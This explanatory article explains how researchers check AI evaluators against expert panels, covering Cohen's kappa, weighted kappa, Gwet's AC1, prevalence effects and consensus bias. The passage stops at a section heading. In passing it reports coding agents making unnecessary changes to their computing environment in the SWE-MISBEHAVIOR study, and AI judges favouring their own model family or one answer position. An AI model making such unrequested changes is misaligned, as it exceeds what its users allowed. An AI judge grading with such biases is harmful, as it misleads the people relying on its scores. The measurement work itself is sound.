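# Agreement between AI evaluators and human expert panels: Cohen's kappa and the sources of residual disagreement

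## What is compared when an AI evaluator is checked against a panel of experts?

An AI evaluator is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots, that grades the output of another AI system. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or an autograder. The evaluator receives the output, usually with the task that produced it, and a written list of criteria called a rubric. It returns a label such as pass or fail, or a score on a short scale. Some evaluators instead pick the better of two outputs, but grading one output at a time is the usual method, at least in medicine. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found this method in 42 of the 49 studies reviewed.

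To check whether an AI evaluator's grades can be trusted, researchers have experts grade a sample of the same outputs and count how often the two sides agree. They report the result as a percentage or as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. Both are calculated from a small table of counts, and those counts depend on how the researchers chose the sample, what they showed the experts, and how they combined the experts' opinions into one label.

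The main reason for automating grading is volume. A simple script can mark a multiple-choice test, but a long free-text answer needs a reader. *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence* puts one model's answers to 40 clinical cases at 400 to 500 pages. Answers from four models would fill 1,600 to 2,000 pages, and grading them would require knowledge of peripheral vascular surgery, interventional cardiology and neuroendovascular medicine. Such experts are expensive; *Metric Match* (2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists. People also grade more slowly. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, a language model took 22 seconds on average to grade a summary of clinical documents, while human evaluators took 600. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues,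 2026) reports that its best method used less than a thousandth of the time and money that non-expert graders required, but it still urges benchmark developers to validate an autograder against domain experts before using it.

Some of the errors AI evaluators make are systematic. The UK's AI Security Institute points to studies in which they graded outputs from their own model family more highly, or preferred longer answers and ones with certain keywords. Random errors tend to cancel out over many items, but these biases remain however many outputs the model grades. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, therefore advises validating automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample (*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). Practice lags behind this advice.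 Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li and colleagues reviewed, 13 involved no human expert, and the median number of experts in the other 36 was three.

### Why several experts

A single expert is a poor standard for checking an AI evaluator because, when their labels differ, the data don't show which one is the outlier. With several experts, researchers can use the label that most of them chose. They can also measure how often the experts agree with one another and use that as a human baseline for how much agreement to expect from the AI evaluator.

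*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) is an early, detailed account of how much experts can differ. The researchers gave 55 development tasks, with 365 requirements in total, to three AI systems that write software (MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands). Three experts in AI then judged which requirements each system had met. The experts discussed basic standards beforehand but worked from minimal instructions, because the researchers wanted to capture the biases of ordinary human grading. The first round took 58 person-hours, and pairs of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30 percent of the verdicts. The three then spent another 9.5 hours together discussing their differences until they agreed on every requirement.

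The table gives the share of first-round verdicts that matched this later consensus.

| First-round verdict | MetaGPT | GPT-Pilot | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 38bb | 92.6% | 91.0% | 89.9% |
| Evaluator 231a | 92.1% | 87.4% | 89.1% |
| Evaluator cn9o | 83.3% | 76.2% | 78.2% |
| Majority vote of the three | 95.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% |

The majority vote came closer than even the best individual, by 2.5 to 4.4 percentage points, and beat the weakest by 12 to 18.

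This comparison favors the majority vote, because the same three people formed the consensus. When they split 2 to 1, two of the three already held the majority view going into the debate. We can estimate how much the debate changed by assuming that it left every initially unanimous verdict alone. Each split verdict then adds one mismatch to the evaluators' combined total if the consensus followed the majority, and two if it went the other way. Subtracting the majority's mismatches from the combined total gives the share of verdicts on which the experts had split, which was about 27 percent for MetaGPT, 39 percent for GPT-Pilot and 37 percent for OpenHands. On that assumption, the debate overturned the majority in about one split out of six, so one person did sometimes persuade the other two. But the figures cannot show that the consensus was correct, and Zhuge and colleagues grant that some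 errors probably survived it. All three evaluators also co-wrote the paper.

### The procedure

A validation study begins with a sample of outputs, ideally a random one from the material that the AI evaluator will later grade. Simple random sampling can leave very few items in small categories, so some researchers set a minimum for each. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), where a language model sorts test questions by the capabilities and tendencies that matter for EU regulation, the researchers sampled each benchmark in proportion to its size but took at least 30 questions from every one. A benchmark with 6,511 questions, about 3 percent of the collection, therefore contributed 30 questions instead of 20. The full sample came to 597. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), researchers commonly collect expert ratings on a convenience sample, meaning whatever items are easiest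 to obtain. If those items happen to be easy to grade, the study will overstate how well the AI evaluator agrees with experts. The same paper offers a way to calculate how many human ratings a study needs, given how well the AI ratings predict them.

Next, each expert labels the sampled outputs alone, using the rubric. In *Tiny Moves* (2026), a study of AI systems that refine hypotheses, the human raters did not see one another's labels or the AI evaluator's, and they worked from the exact prompt that the AI evaluator had received.

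*Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) used a different check, an audit of verdicts already recorded. The researchers reviewed a random 20 percent of their scored results by hand and confirmed 261 of the 272 verdicts, or 96 percent. Confirming a verdict is an easier test than labelling independently, because a reviewer could accept either verdict on a borderline item. Experts who labelled the same 272 items without seeing the verdicts might well have disagreed with more than 11 of them. Li and colleagues similarly rate a reference standard prepared by experts as the strongest form of validation, because it provides an independent basis for comparison with the judge's scores, and rate a review of the judge's finished work as weaker.

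Researchers then have to combine the experts' labels into one label per item, the panel consensus. The simplest method is a majority vote. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compared the majority label of three financial analysts, each with about ten years' experience, with the majority label of three language models on 4,052 items. With three raters and two possible labels, there is always a majority.

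Discussion is the main alternative to voting. It can catch plain oversights that could only be outvoted otherwise, but it takes more time and gives a persuasive member extra weight. Zhuge and colleagues recommend discussion for small panels and suggest a majority vote among more than five people where more are available. In *Bench-2-CoP*, the experts also settled their disagreements by discussion, but their labels overlapped on only 20 percent of the sample, so most of the reference labels apparently rest on one person's reading.

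*Tiny Moves* counts an error as present only if both of its annotators flagged it independently. This keeps doubtful errors out of the reference, but more of the AI evaluator's flags will look unfounded. In its main comparison, *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compares the AI evaluator with each annotator separately instead of with a consensus. Six annotators labelled 30 responses each, which gave two human labels for each of 90 responses and 180 comparisons in all. This method keeps every annotator's opinion, but wherever the two annotators gave different yes-or-no labels, the AI evaluator was bound to disagree with one of them.

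The AI evaluator grades the same items as the experts, under conditions as close to theirs as possible. For *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, researchers gave several language models the rubric that clinicians had used to grade replies to patients, kept the same randomised and blinded set-up, and withheld the clinicians' scores. If researchers adjust the evaluator's prompt until it matches the experts on a sample, they need fresh items to test how it will do on new outputs.

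The last step is to cross-tabulate the labels by counting how many items received each combination of panel label and AI label. The resulting table contains much more information than the share of exact matches. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares an AI evaluator with the pooled labels of five experts on a five-level score. The two matched exactly on only 66.7 percent of 135 examples, but the table shows that they were more than one level apart on just two.

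### An example of 100 outputs

In a hypothetical study, three experts and an AI evaluator each label the same 100 outputs pass or fail. The panel consensus is the experts' majority vote.

| | Panel: fail | Panel: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator: fail | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| AI evaluator: pass | 6 | 64 | 70 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The AI evaluator and the panel agree on 24 + 64 = 88 outputs, so the observed agreement is 88 percent. The other 12 are the residual disagreement. Six are AI-only flags, where the AI evaluator reports a problem and the panel consensus does not, and six are panel-only flags, where the reverse is true. Each side fails 30 outputs, so comparing only the failure rates would show no difference, even though the panel passes a fifth of the outputs that the AI evaluator fails.

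The table above does not show how the experts voted. They were unanimous on 80 outputs and split 2 to 1 on the remaining 20:

| Expert vote | Outputs | AI agrees with panel | AI-only flags | Panel-only flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 80 | 76 | 2 | 2 |
| Split 2 to 1 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 100 | 88 | 6 | 6 |

Eight of the 12 disagreements are on items where the experts were split. Because there are only two labels, one expert must have chosen the same label as the AI evaluator on each of these items. On the other four, all three experts chose the opposite label from the AI evaluator.

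The choice of consensus rule also moves outputs between the cells, even when every individual verdict by the experts and the AI stays the same. If the study had counted a fail only when all three experts gave one, the four panel-only flags on split items would become agreements, because the panel would pass those outputs too. Any of the 24 shared fails that rested on a 2 to 1 vote would become AI-only flags.

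### Three readings of a disagreement

Suppose the outputs are summaries of patient records, and the rubric requires a fail if a summary leaves out a medicine that the patient is currently taking. The AI evaluator fails a summary for leaving out a blood thinner, but the panel passes it. The AI evaluator may be wrong because the summary lists the drug under its brand name. Or the panel may be wrong because the drug appears only once, deep in a long record, and the experts missed it. It could also be that the patient's surgeon paused the drug last week ahead of an operation, and the rubric allows both answers because it doesn't define whether a paused medicine is one the patient is "currently taking".

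All three happen in practice. The biases that UK AISI describes produce errors of the first kind. Zhuge and colleagues found that the evaluators on their panel could easily go wrong when they missed a piece of information, such as a message pointing to a small but severe bug.

The same study also shows how a rubric can allow either answer. One evaluator later reported accepting code if it ran and did the job, while another reported judging the code by eye without running it and being lenient about vague requirements. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives a case with AI evaluators. Three experts labelled each of 100 samples, and all three language models tested were stricter than the experts' majority about whether an output satisfied a rubric item. The paper suggests that the two sides probably treated partial fulfilment differently, which would not be a mistake by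 either side if the rubric did not specify whether partial fulfilment counts.

The cross-tabulation counts every output flagged only by the AI in the same cell, whatever the reason for the disagreement. A false alarm calls for a better evaluator, a real fault that three experts overlooked calls for a corrected reference label, and a disagreement caused by unclear wording in the rubric calls for a clearer rubric. Someone has to re-examine the output to determine which applies.

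## How is Cohen's kappa calculated, and when does it mislead?

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how well two raters agree when they sort the same items into categories. Two raters who both pass most outputs will agree on many of them even if their verdicts have nothing to do with each other. Cohen's formula subtracts that much agreement from the observed figure and compares the remainder with the largest remainder possible:

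κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two raters labelled independently, each at their own usual rates. κ is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

In the hypothetical study of 100 outputs, the panel and the AI evaluator each fail 30 outputs and pass 70. If they labelled independently at those rates, both would fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the outputs and both would pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent, so p_e = 0.58. They actually agree on 88 outputs, which is 30 more than the 58 expected by chance. The most they could exceed chance by is 42, so κ = 0.30/0.42 = 0.71.

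The "chance" agreement p_e is calculated entirely from the table's row and column totals, so the term does not imply that anyone guessed. Two careful raters with these totals get the same p_e as two careless ones.

Rearranging the formula shows that raw agreement exceeds κ by (1 − p_o) × p_e/(1 − p_e). In the example, this is 0.12 × 0.58/0.42, or 17 percentage points. Readers can use this calculation to check whether chance can explain a gap that a study reports.

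### How much 100 items settle

If the 100 outputs are a random sample, the standard error of κ is approximately √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), where n is the number of items. Here it is √(0.88 × 0.12/100) / 0.42 = 0.077. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of κ, from about 0.56 to 0.87. Halving its width would take 400 outputs, and narrowing it to ±0.05 would take about 920.

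The standard error formula treats p_e as exact, which is tolerable here but a poor approximation when one label is rare. The interval reflects only the variation from sampling outputs. It leaves out variation between panels, which might vote differently on the 20 outputs that split the experts.

Researchers often describe κ in words, using a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. It calls values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* points out, but still recommended them as a guideline. On this scale, 0.71 is "substantial", but its interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

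κ also depends on the number of labels, which a larger sample would not fix. Suppose two raters each choose the right label 85 percent of the time, independently, and spread their errors evenly over the wrong labels. With two equally common labels, κ is 0.49, or "moderate". With five, κ is 0.66, or "substantial", although the raters are no more accurate.

### Ordered grades and larger panels

Ordinary κ counts every disagreement equally. That suits pass/fail judgments, but on a scale of grades it makes sense to count small disagreements less than large ones. Weighted κ, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each disagreement a weight that grows with the distance between the two grades. For grades one and two steps apart, linear weights are 1 and 2, and quadratic weights are 1 and 4. Weighted κ is 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected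 by chance.

Suppose the hypothetical study had divided its passes into outputs with minor flaws and sound ones:

| | Panel: fail | Panel: minor flaws | Panel: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI evaluator: fail | 24 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| AI evaluator: minor flaws | 5 | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| AI evaluator: sound | 1 | 5 | 34 | 40 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 | 100 |

The grades match on 78 of the 100 outputs, and chance predicts 34 matches, so the unweighted κ is 0.44/0.66 = 0.67. Of the 22 mismatches, 20 are one step apart and 2 are two steps apart; chance predicts 42 and 24, respectively. κ is 1 − 24/90 = 0.73 with linear weights and 1 − 28/138 = 0.80 with quadratic weights. A weighted κ is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the weights.

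Quadratic weights do not always give a higher κ than linear weights. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, κ for the number of citation reasons was 0.91 with linear weights and 0.85 with quadratic weights, presumably because a few of the counts were far apart.

Cohen's κ compares only two raters at a time. Fleiss's kappa covers a whole panel by averaging, across items, the share of rater pairs that agree, and it calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement, as weighted kappa is, and it can handle missing ratings and ordered scales. Researchers mostly use Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha to measure how well the experts agree with one another.

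### A gap of 33 to 41 points on MT-Bench

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) make the strongest recent case for κ in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 language models from nine providers as judges on three benchmarks with existing reference labels, and collected about 541,000 judgments to measure agreement, consistency and bias. One of the benchmarks, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions for chatbots. A judge picks the better of two chatbots' answers or declares a tie.

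On 2,391 such comparisons, the judges matched the human label 79 to 85 percent of the time, but κ was only 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's κ was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement. They reason that with three balanced labels, p_e is about 1/3 and a judge with 85 percent agreement has a κ of about 0.48.

This does not follow. If p_e is 1/3, raw agreement of 85 percent gives κ = 0.78, so the correction for chance removes only 7.5 points. κ would fall to 0.48 only if p_e were about 0.71, which would require one label to be far more common than the others. Chance agreement is lowest when both raters use all the labels equally often, so Norman and colleagues are also wrong to write that balanced labels raise it.

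Ties probably explain much of the gap. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the humans called a tie, whereas κ apparently includes them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reports agreement both ways. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 and the human judges, who were mostly graduate students, agreed on 85 percent of comparisons without ties and 66 percent with them. If p_e is 1/3, 66 percent corresponds to a κ of 0.49, almost exactly the κ that Norman and colleagues give for a judge with 85 percent raw agreement. On these figures, 19 points of the 36-point gap come from ties and 17 from the correction for chance.

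The division is rough, because the older study tested a 2023 model and counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the two answers swapped places. Still, it suggests a different problem from the one Norman and colleagues describe. Judges and humans often disagree about whether two answers are equally good, and a raw figure that leaves out ties doesn't show this.

In their results on RewardBench, which has only two labels, the gap between raw agreement and κ is closer to what correcting for chance alone would produce. With two labels, p_e is about 0.5, so κ should be lower than raw agreement by roughly the disagreement rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed with the reference on 4.4 percent of items, and its κ was 5.9 points below its raw agreement.

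The study also gives reasons not to rely on a single κ. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by κ on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, where the labels record whether an answer is objectively correct. Two other judges gave nearly identical verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, yet clearly favored answers in one position, so their consistency did not make them accurate.

RewardBench's standard set-up always puts the better answer in position A, which makes κ exactly 0 for every judge. A judge that chooses A 95 percent of the time has an observed agreement of 95 percent, but its chance agreement is also 95 percent. After the researchers shuffled the positions, κ ranged from 0.62 to 0.90.

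### When the problem is rare

A less extreme version of this happens whenever one label is much more common than the other. As one label comes to dominate, p_e approaches 1 and the range between chance and perfect agreement shrinks, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described this in "High agreement but low kappa" in 1990, and researchers now call it the prevalence problem or prevalence paradox.

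The AI evaluator in the hypothetical study flags 24 of the 30 outputs that the panel fails, a sensitivity of 80 percent. It passes 64 of the 70 that the panel passes, a specificity of 91 percent. The table takes the panel's verdict as correct and shows what would happen if the evaluator kept both rates while faulty outputs became rarer.

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Raw agreement | κ | Share of flags that are correct |
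|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 0.71 | 90% |
| 30% | 88% | 0.71 | 80% |
| 5% | 91% | 0.43 | 33% |
| 1% | 91% | 0.14 | 9% |

κ drops from "substantial" to "slight" although the evaluator is just as good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones. It is therefore risky to compare κ between two studies with different fault rates. But the drop is not a pure artefact either. In the last row about 11 flags in 12 are false alarms, which matters a great deal to whoever has to check them.

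κ can also be more informative than raw agreement when problems are rare. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, construct a case with two judges and 100 AI-written medical notes. Clinicians consider five of the notes unsafe because an instruction about emergency care is missing. Judge A passes everything. Judge B catches all five unsafe notes but also flags five safe ones.

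| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe notes flagged (sensitivity) | 0 of 5 (0%) | 5 of 5 (100%) |
| Safe notes passed (specificity) | 95 of 95 (100%) | 90 of 95 (95%) |
| Observed agreement | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement | 0.05 × 0 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 | 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.86 |
| κ | 0 | 0.09/0.14 = 0.64 |

The two judges have the same raw agreement, but κ correctly puts Judge B far ahead. The counts show that Judge A is useless, but a κ of 0 alone would not, because good judges also scored 0 on the unshuffled version of RewardBench.

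Even when faults are common, κ does not distinguish between missed faults and false alarms. Suppose the evaluator in the hypothetical study still agreed with the panel on 24 fails and 64 passes, but only the evaluator failed the other 12 outputs. It would then catch everything that the panel fails, and κ would be 0.72. If only the panel failed those 12, the evaluator would miss 12 of the panel's 36 fails, with the same κ. A hospital that wants to catch unsafe notes would find the first evaluator much more useful.

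Missed faults of this kind occur in real evaluations too. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of a pediatric decision-support system in which AI judges agreed with physicians on a graded safety scale. But when prompted to pass or fail each answer, the same judges passed 89 to 100 percent of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

For each yes-or-no criterion, Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the full two-by-two table and state which label counts as positive. They also ask for sensitivity, specificity, predictive values (how often a flag or a pass is correct) and an agreement coefficient with its confidence interval. Sensitivity and specificity require a reference standard that the researchers set in advance and independently of the judge. If the clinicians' ratings are only a comparison, the appropriate terms are positive and negative percent agreement,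 which are calculated from the same cells but do not imply that the clinicians are right.

### Near-zero kappa in SWE-MISBEHAVIOR

Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, looked for unwanted actions by coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. They used a language model to judge four kinds of misbehavior: reading the wrong files, failing to follow instructions, making unnecessary changes to the computing environment, and wasting resources. To check its judgments, three annotators labelled 200 agent runs, and their majority vote served as the reference. Each cell below gives raw agreement with that vote, followed by κ.

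| Judge | File reading | Instruction following | Environment changes | Resource use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 96.5%, 0.85 | 72.0%, 0.37 | 92.5%, −0.01 | 93.5%, −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.0%, 0.08 | 68.5%, −0.12 | 98.0%, −0.01 | 98.0%, −0.01 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.0%, −0.01 | 70.5%, −0.03 | 74.0%, −0.01 | 48.0%, 0.01 |

Do and colleagues attribute the scores below zero largely to the prevalence problem. In many of the tasks, agents rarely changed the environment or wasted resources, so p_e was close to 1. They also read the judges' reasoning and found that disagreements were concentrated in runs with very long logs.

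The rarity of violations explains how κ can be −0.01 despite 98 percent agreement. If the researchers calculated κ on all 200 runs, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the annotators disagreed on four. With four disagreements, a single violation flagged by both would have raised κ to about 0.32. The slightly negative κ therefore means that both sides flagged violations, but never in the same run.

The same reasoning applies to Gemini-3-Flash on environment changes and resource use, with larger consequences because Do and colleagues chose that model as the benchmark's judge. According to its verdicts, one combination of agent and model made unnecessary changes to its environment in 53 percent of runs on one group of tasks. If κ does cover all 200 runs, the validation sample contains no run that both the judge and the annotators' majority labelled as having such a violation, and the 92.5 percent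 agreement comes entirely from runs that both labelled clean.

Rarity does not explain every low kappa in the table, because raw agreement was sometimes low too. On resource use, DeepSeek-V3.2 disagreed with the annotators on more than half the runs. On instruction following, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a kappa of −0.12 and raw agreement of only 68.5 percent.

### Should AC1 replace kappa?

In 2008, the statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different remedy, a coefficient called AC1 that keeps the form of κ but changes the chance term. With two labels, this term is p_e = 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' flagging rates. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that it can never exceed 0.5. A related coefficient, AC2, handles ordered grades.

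The probability that two labels drawn at random from the pooled set differ is also 2π(1 − π). The chance agreement in AC1 therefore equals the chance disagreement in Fleiss's kappa. As one label becomes rare, the chance term in κ rises towards 1, while the one in AC1 falls towards 0. Gwet argues, roughly, that raters guess only on the items they find hard, so their agreement on a very common label is mostly not due to chance.

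In the hypothetical study, π is 0.3 and p_e is 0.42, so AC1 is 0.46/0.58 = 0.79, compared with a κ of 0.71. If the share of faulty outputs dropped to 1 percent while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, κ would fall to 0.14 but AC1 would rise to 0.90.

Several recent studies have switched from κ to AC1 or AC2 because their labels are lopsided. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), language models decide which papers belong in a literature review. The study uses AC1 because some reviews include or exclude nearly every paper, so a few mistakes would lower κ sharply. *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026) similarly makes AC1 its main measure because relevant documents are scarce in search results. For legal document recommendation, *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) prefers AC2 to both κ and Krippendorff's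 alpha.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, AC1 and prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in its validation table, but not κ. With two labels, PABAK equals 2p_o − 1, where p_o is raw agreement, so it adds no information beyond raw agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports κ alongside AC1 and raw agreement, even though κ was 0.000 on subsets where one annotator always chose the same label.

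The case for switching looks strongest in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026). Three experts labelled 200 responses. On the language criterion, pairs of experts agreed 99.0 percent of the time, yet the average κ was 0.17. The less common label made up only 0.7 percent of the 600 labels, or about four. That is too few to measure agreement on that label reliably, and it would be misleading to call the experts' overall agreement "slight".

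The same study shows that κ is not always low when a label is rare. Refusals made up only 5.2 percent of the labels, but κ on that criterion was 0.72 because the experts mostly agreed about which responses were refusals. κ is worth keeping because, when a problem occurs in a few percent of items and there are enough cases to count, a κ near zero usually means that the two sides are flagging different items.

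AC1 can conceal a judge's failure to catch unsafe notes. Judge A never flags anything, so it misses every unsafe note, yet its AC1 is slightly higher than Judge B's (0.947 versus 0.942). For Judge A, π is 0.025 and p_e is 0.049. For Judge B, π is 0.075 and p_e is 0.139.

In another pair of constructed cases from Abou Mrad and colleagues, a judge reviews 100 notes, misses five unsafe ones and raises five false alarms, so raw agreement is 90 percent. If 50 notes are unsafe, sensitivity is 90 percent, and κ and AC1 are both 0.80. If only the five missed notes are unsafe, sensitivity is zero and κ is −0.05, but AC1 rises to 0.89.

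The empirical support for AC1 is also thinner than its popularity suggests. For example, *From Judgments to Issues* cites *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013), which covers 67 patients interviewed for personality disorders and which Gwet co-wrote. Neither fact makes the comparison wrong, but it can only show that AC1 is higher or steadier than κ when raters mostly agree, not that a high AC1 means the raters recognise the rare cases.

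Switching coefficients also makes results harder to compare. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that AC1 and κ values are not comparable and that Landis and Koch's labels do not suit AC1. A paper that calls an AC1 of 0.90 "almost perfect" is using a scale made for κ.

Norman and colleagues want κ or Krippendorff's alpha to be the main figure, alongside checks for position bias and results from at least two benchmarks. This is reasonable for common labels. When faults are rare, neither κ nor AC1 is a good main figure, and reports should first give the number of faults caught and missed. The study of literature screening reports, next to AC1, the number of relevant papers that the language model wrongly excluded, which it calls "lost evidence".

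Estimating sensitivity precisely takes many faulty outputs. Judge B caught all five of the faulty outputs, but the exact 95 percent confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 48 to 100 percent. If the true sensitivity is about 80 percent, estimating it to within 10 points takes roughly 60 faulty outputs. At a fault rate of 1 percent, experts would have to label about 6,000 randomly chosen outputs to find that many.

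Researchers can save labour by adding suspected failures to the sample. This leaves sensitivity and specificity roughly unchanged, as long as the added failures are no easier to spot than ordinary ones. But it changes raw agreement, κ, AC1 and the share of flags that are correct, so Abou Mrad and colleagues ask for separate results from the random and enriched samples.

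## How much agreement can be expected when the experts disagree among themselves?

When two experts give the same output different labels, an AI evaluator can match only one of them, so a κ below 1 does not necessarily mean that the evaluator made a mistake. Its score should therefore be compared with the experts' agreement with one another, and both figures must measure the same kind of agreement.

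In the hypothetical study, the three experts were unanimous on 80 outputs and split 2 to 1 on the other 20. All three pairs of experts agree on a unanimous output and one pair agrees on a split output, so the average agreement between two experts is (80 × 1 + 20 × 1/3)/100 = 86.7 percent. If half of the split votes had a majority for "fail", 30 percent of the 300 expert labels are fails. Chance agreement is then 0.58, as before, and Fleiss's kappa is 0.287/0.42 = 0.68.

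The AI evaluator's κ of 0.71 measures agreement with the experts' majority vote, whereas the experts' κ of 0.68 measures agreement between individuals. The higher figure therefore doesn't show that the evaluator agrees with the experts better than they agree among themselves. The next table shows how often the evaluator matched individual experts.

| | Outputs | Experts matching the AI on each | Matches |
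|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, AI agrees | 76 | 3 | 228 |
| Unanimous, AI disagrees | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Split, AI sides with the majority | 12 | 2 | 24 |
| Split, AI sides with the lone expert | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| All | 100 | | 260 of 300 |

That is 86.7 percent again, with an average κ of 0.68. The evaluator agrees with an expert exactly as often as another expert does.

The opposite error is to judge the AI evaluator by how often the experts match their own majority vote. They do so on 80 + 20 × 2/3 = 93.3 percent of outputs, for a κ of 0.84, which would make the evaluator look much worse than the experts. The comparison is unfair because each expert helped to form that majority and the evaluator did not.

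### How a consensus flatters a rater

A majority vote cancels some of the individual experts' errors. Suppose every output has a right label, and each expert independently finds it 92.8 percent of the time. Two such experts agree on 86.7 percent of outputs, as in the example, while the majority of three is right 98.5 percent of the time. A fourth, equally accurate expert would agree with any one colleague on 86.7 percent of outputs but with the majority on 91.6 percent, for a κ of about 0.80, because the majority's labels contain fewer errors than any one expert's.

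How much measuring against a consensus raises agreement depends on why the experts disagree. At one extreme, they might find 73 outputs easy and in effect guess at random on the other 27 or so. That would also produce about 20 split votes, but a majority vote wouldn't remove any error from the guesses. A fourth expert would match the majority on all the easy outputs and half of the hard ones, or 86.7 percent overall. So a fourth expert would probably have a kappa between 0.68 and 0.80 against this consensus, and the AI evaluator's 0.71 is near the bottom of that range.

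The effect can be much larger when the reference is an average over many people. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026), 16 practising managers and an AI evaluator, Claude Sonnet 4.5, rated AI-written advice for ten business decisions from 1 to 5 on four criteria. The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the items in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.158 across the 120 pairs of managers, but was 0.715 between the AI evaluator and the mean of all 16 managers.

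Ozturk Birim and colleagues conclude that the evaluator follows the aggregate opinion more consistently than any single expert follows another. This is too strong, because one pair of managers reached 0.88. The two averages are also not like for like. If k raters have similar spreads and an average correlation of r with one another, a further rater of the same kind should have this correlation with their mean:

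r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, the formula gives 0.34, which is roughly what one manager would score against the mean of the other 15. (The formula is for ordinary correlations, so it is only approximate for ranks.) Compared with this figure, the AI evaluator's 0.715 is still higher, but by a factor of about two instead of four and a half.

Scores can also correlate highly without being close. The evaluator's scores averaged 3.53 and the managers' 4.58, and the evaluator came within one point of the managers' mean on only 57.5 percent of the 40 ratings. The managers' scores clustered near the top of the scale, which left few differences to rank and probably explains part of their low agreement with one another.

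### Comparing individuals with individuals

The simplest remedy is to do what the table above does and set the AI evaluator's average κ with single experts beside the experts' average κ with one another. Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, turned this into a test and applied it to 54 language models. The models and three trained annotators scored 1,994 answers as wrong, partly right or right by comparing them with reference answers. A model first needed a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' mean score, which 36 models achieved. The researchers then calculated

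z = (κ_AI − μ) / σ

Here κ_AI is the average of the model's κ with each annotator, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the three κ values between annotators. Of the models that met the correlation requirement, 23 had a z between −1 and 1, which Han and colleagues call "human-like", and four had a z above 1, which they call "super-consistent".

These labels divide the models more sharply than the data support. There are only three pairs of annotators, so σ is a standard deviation of three numbers. It also increases when the annotators agree with one another less evenly, which perversely widens the range that counts as human-like. The super-consistent models have κ values of 0.804 to 0.813, at most 0.012 above the annotators' average of 0.801.

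The z values don't fit that average either. A model with a κ of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which implies a μ of about 0.78. GPT-4.5 counts as human-like with a κ of 0.806, while a model with a slightly lower κ of 0.804 counts as super-consistent. Han and colleagues write that the human average varies with the model in the group, but their formula for μ uses only the annotators' labels, which should not change with the model. It is safer to conclude that the best models agreed with an annotator about as often as another annotator did. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether a super-consistent model is more reliable or ignores subtleties.

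### The alternative annotator test

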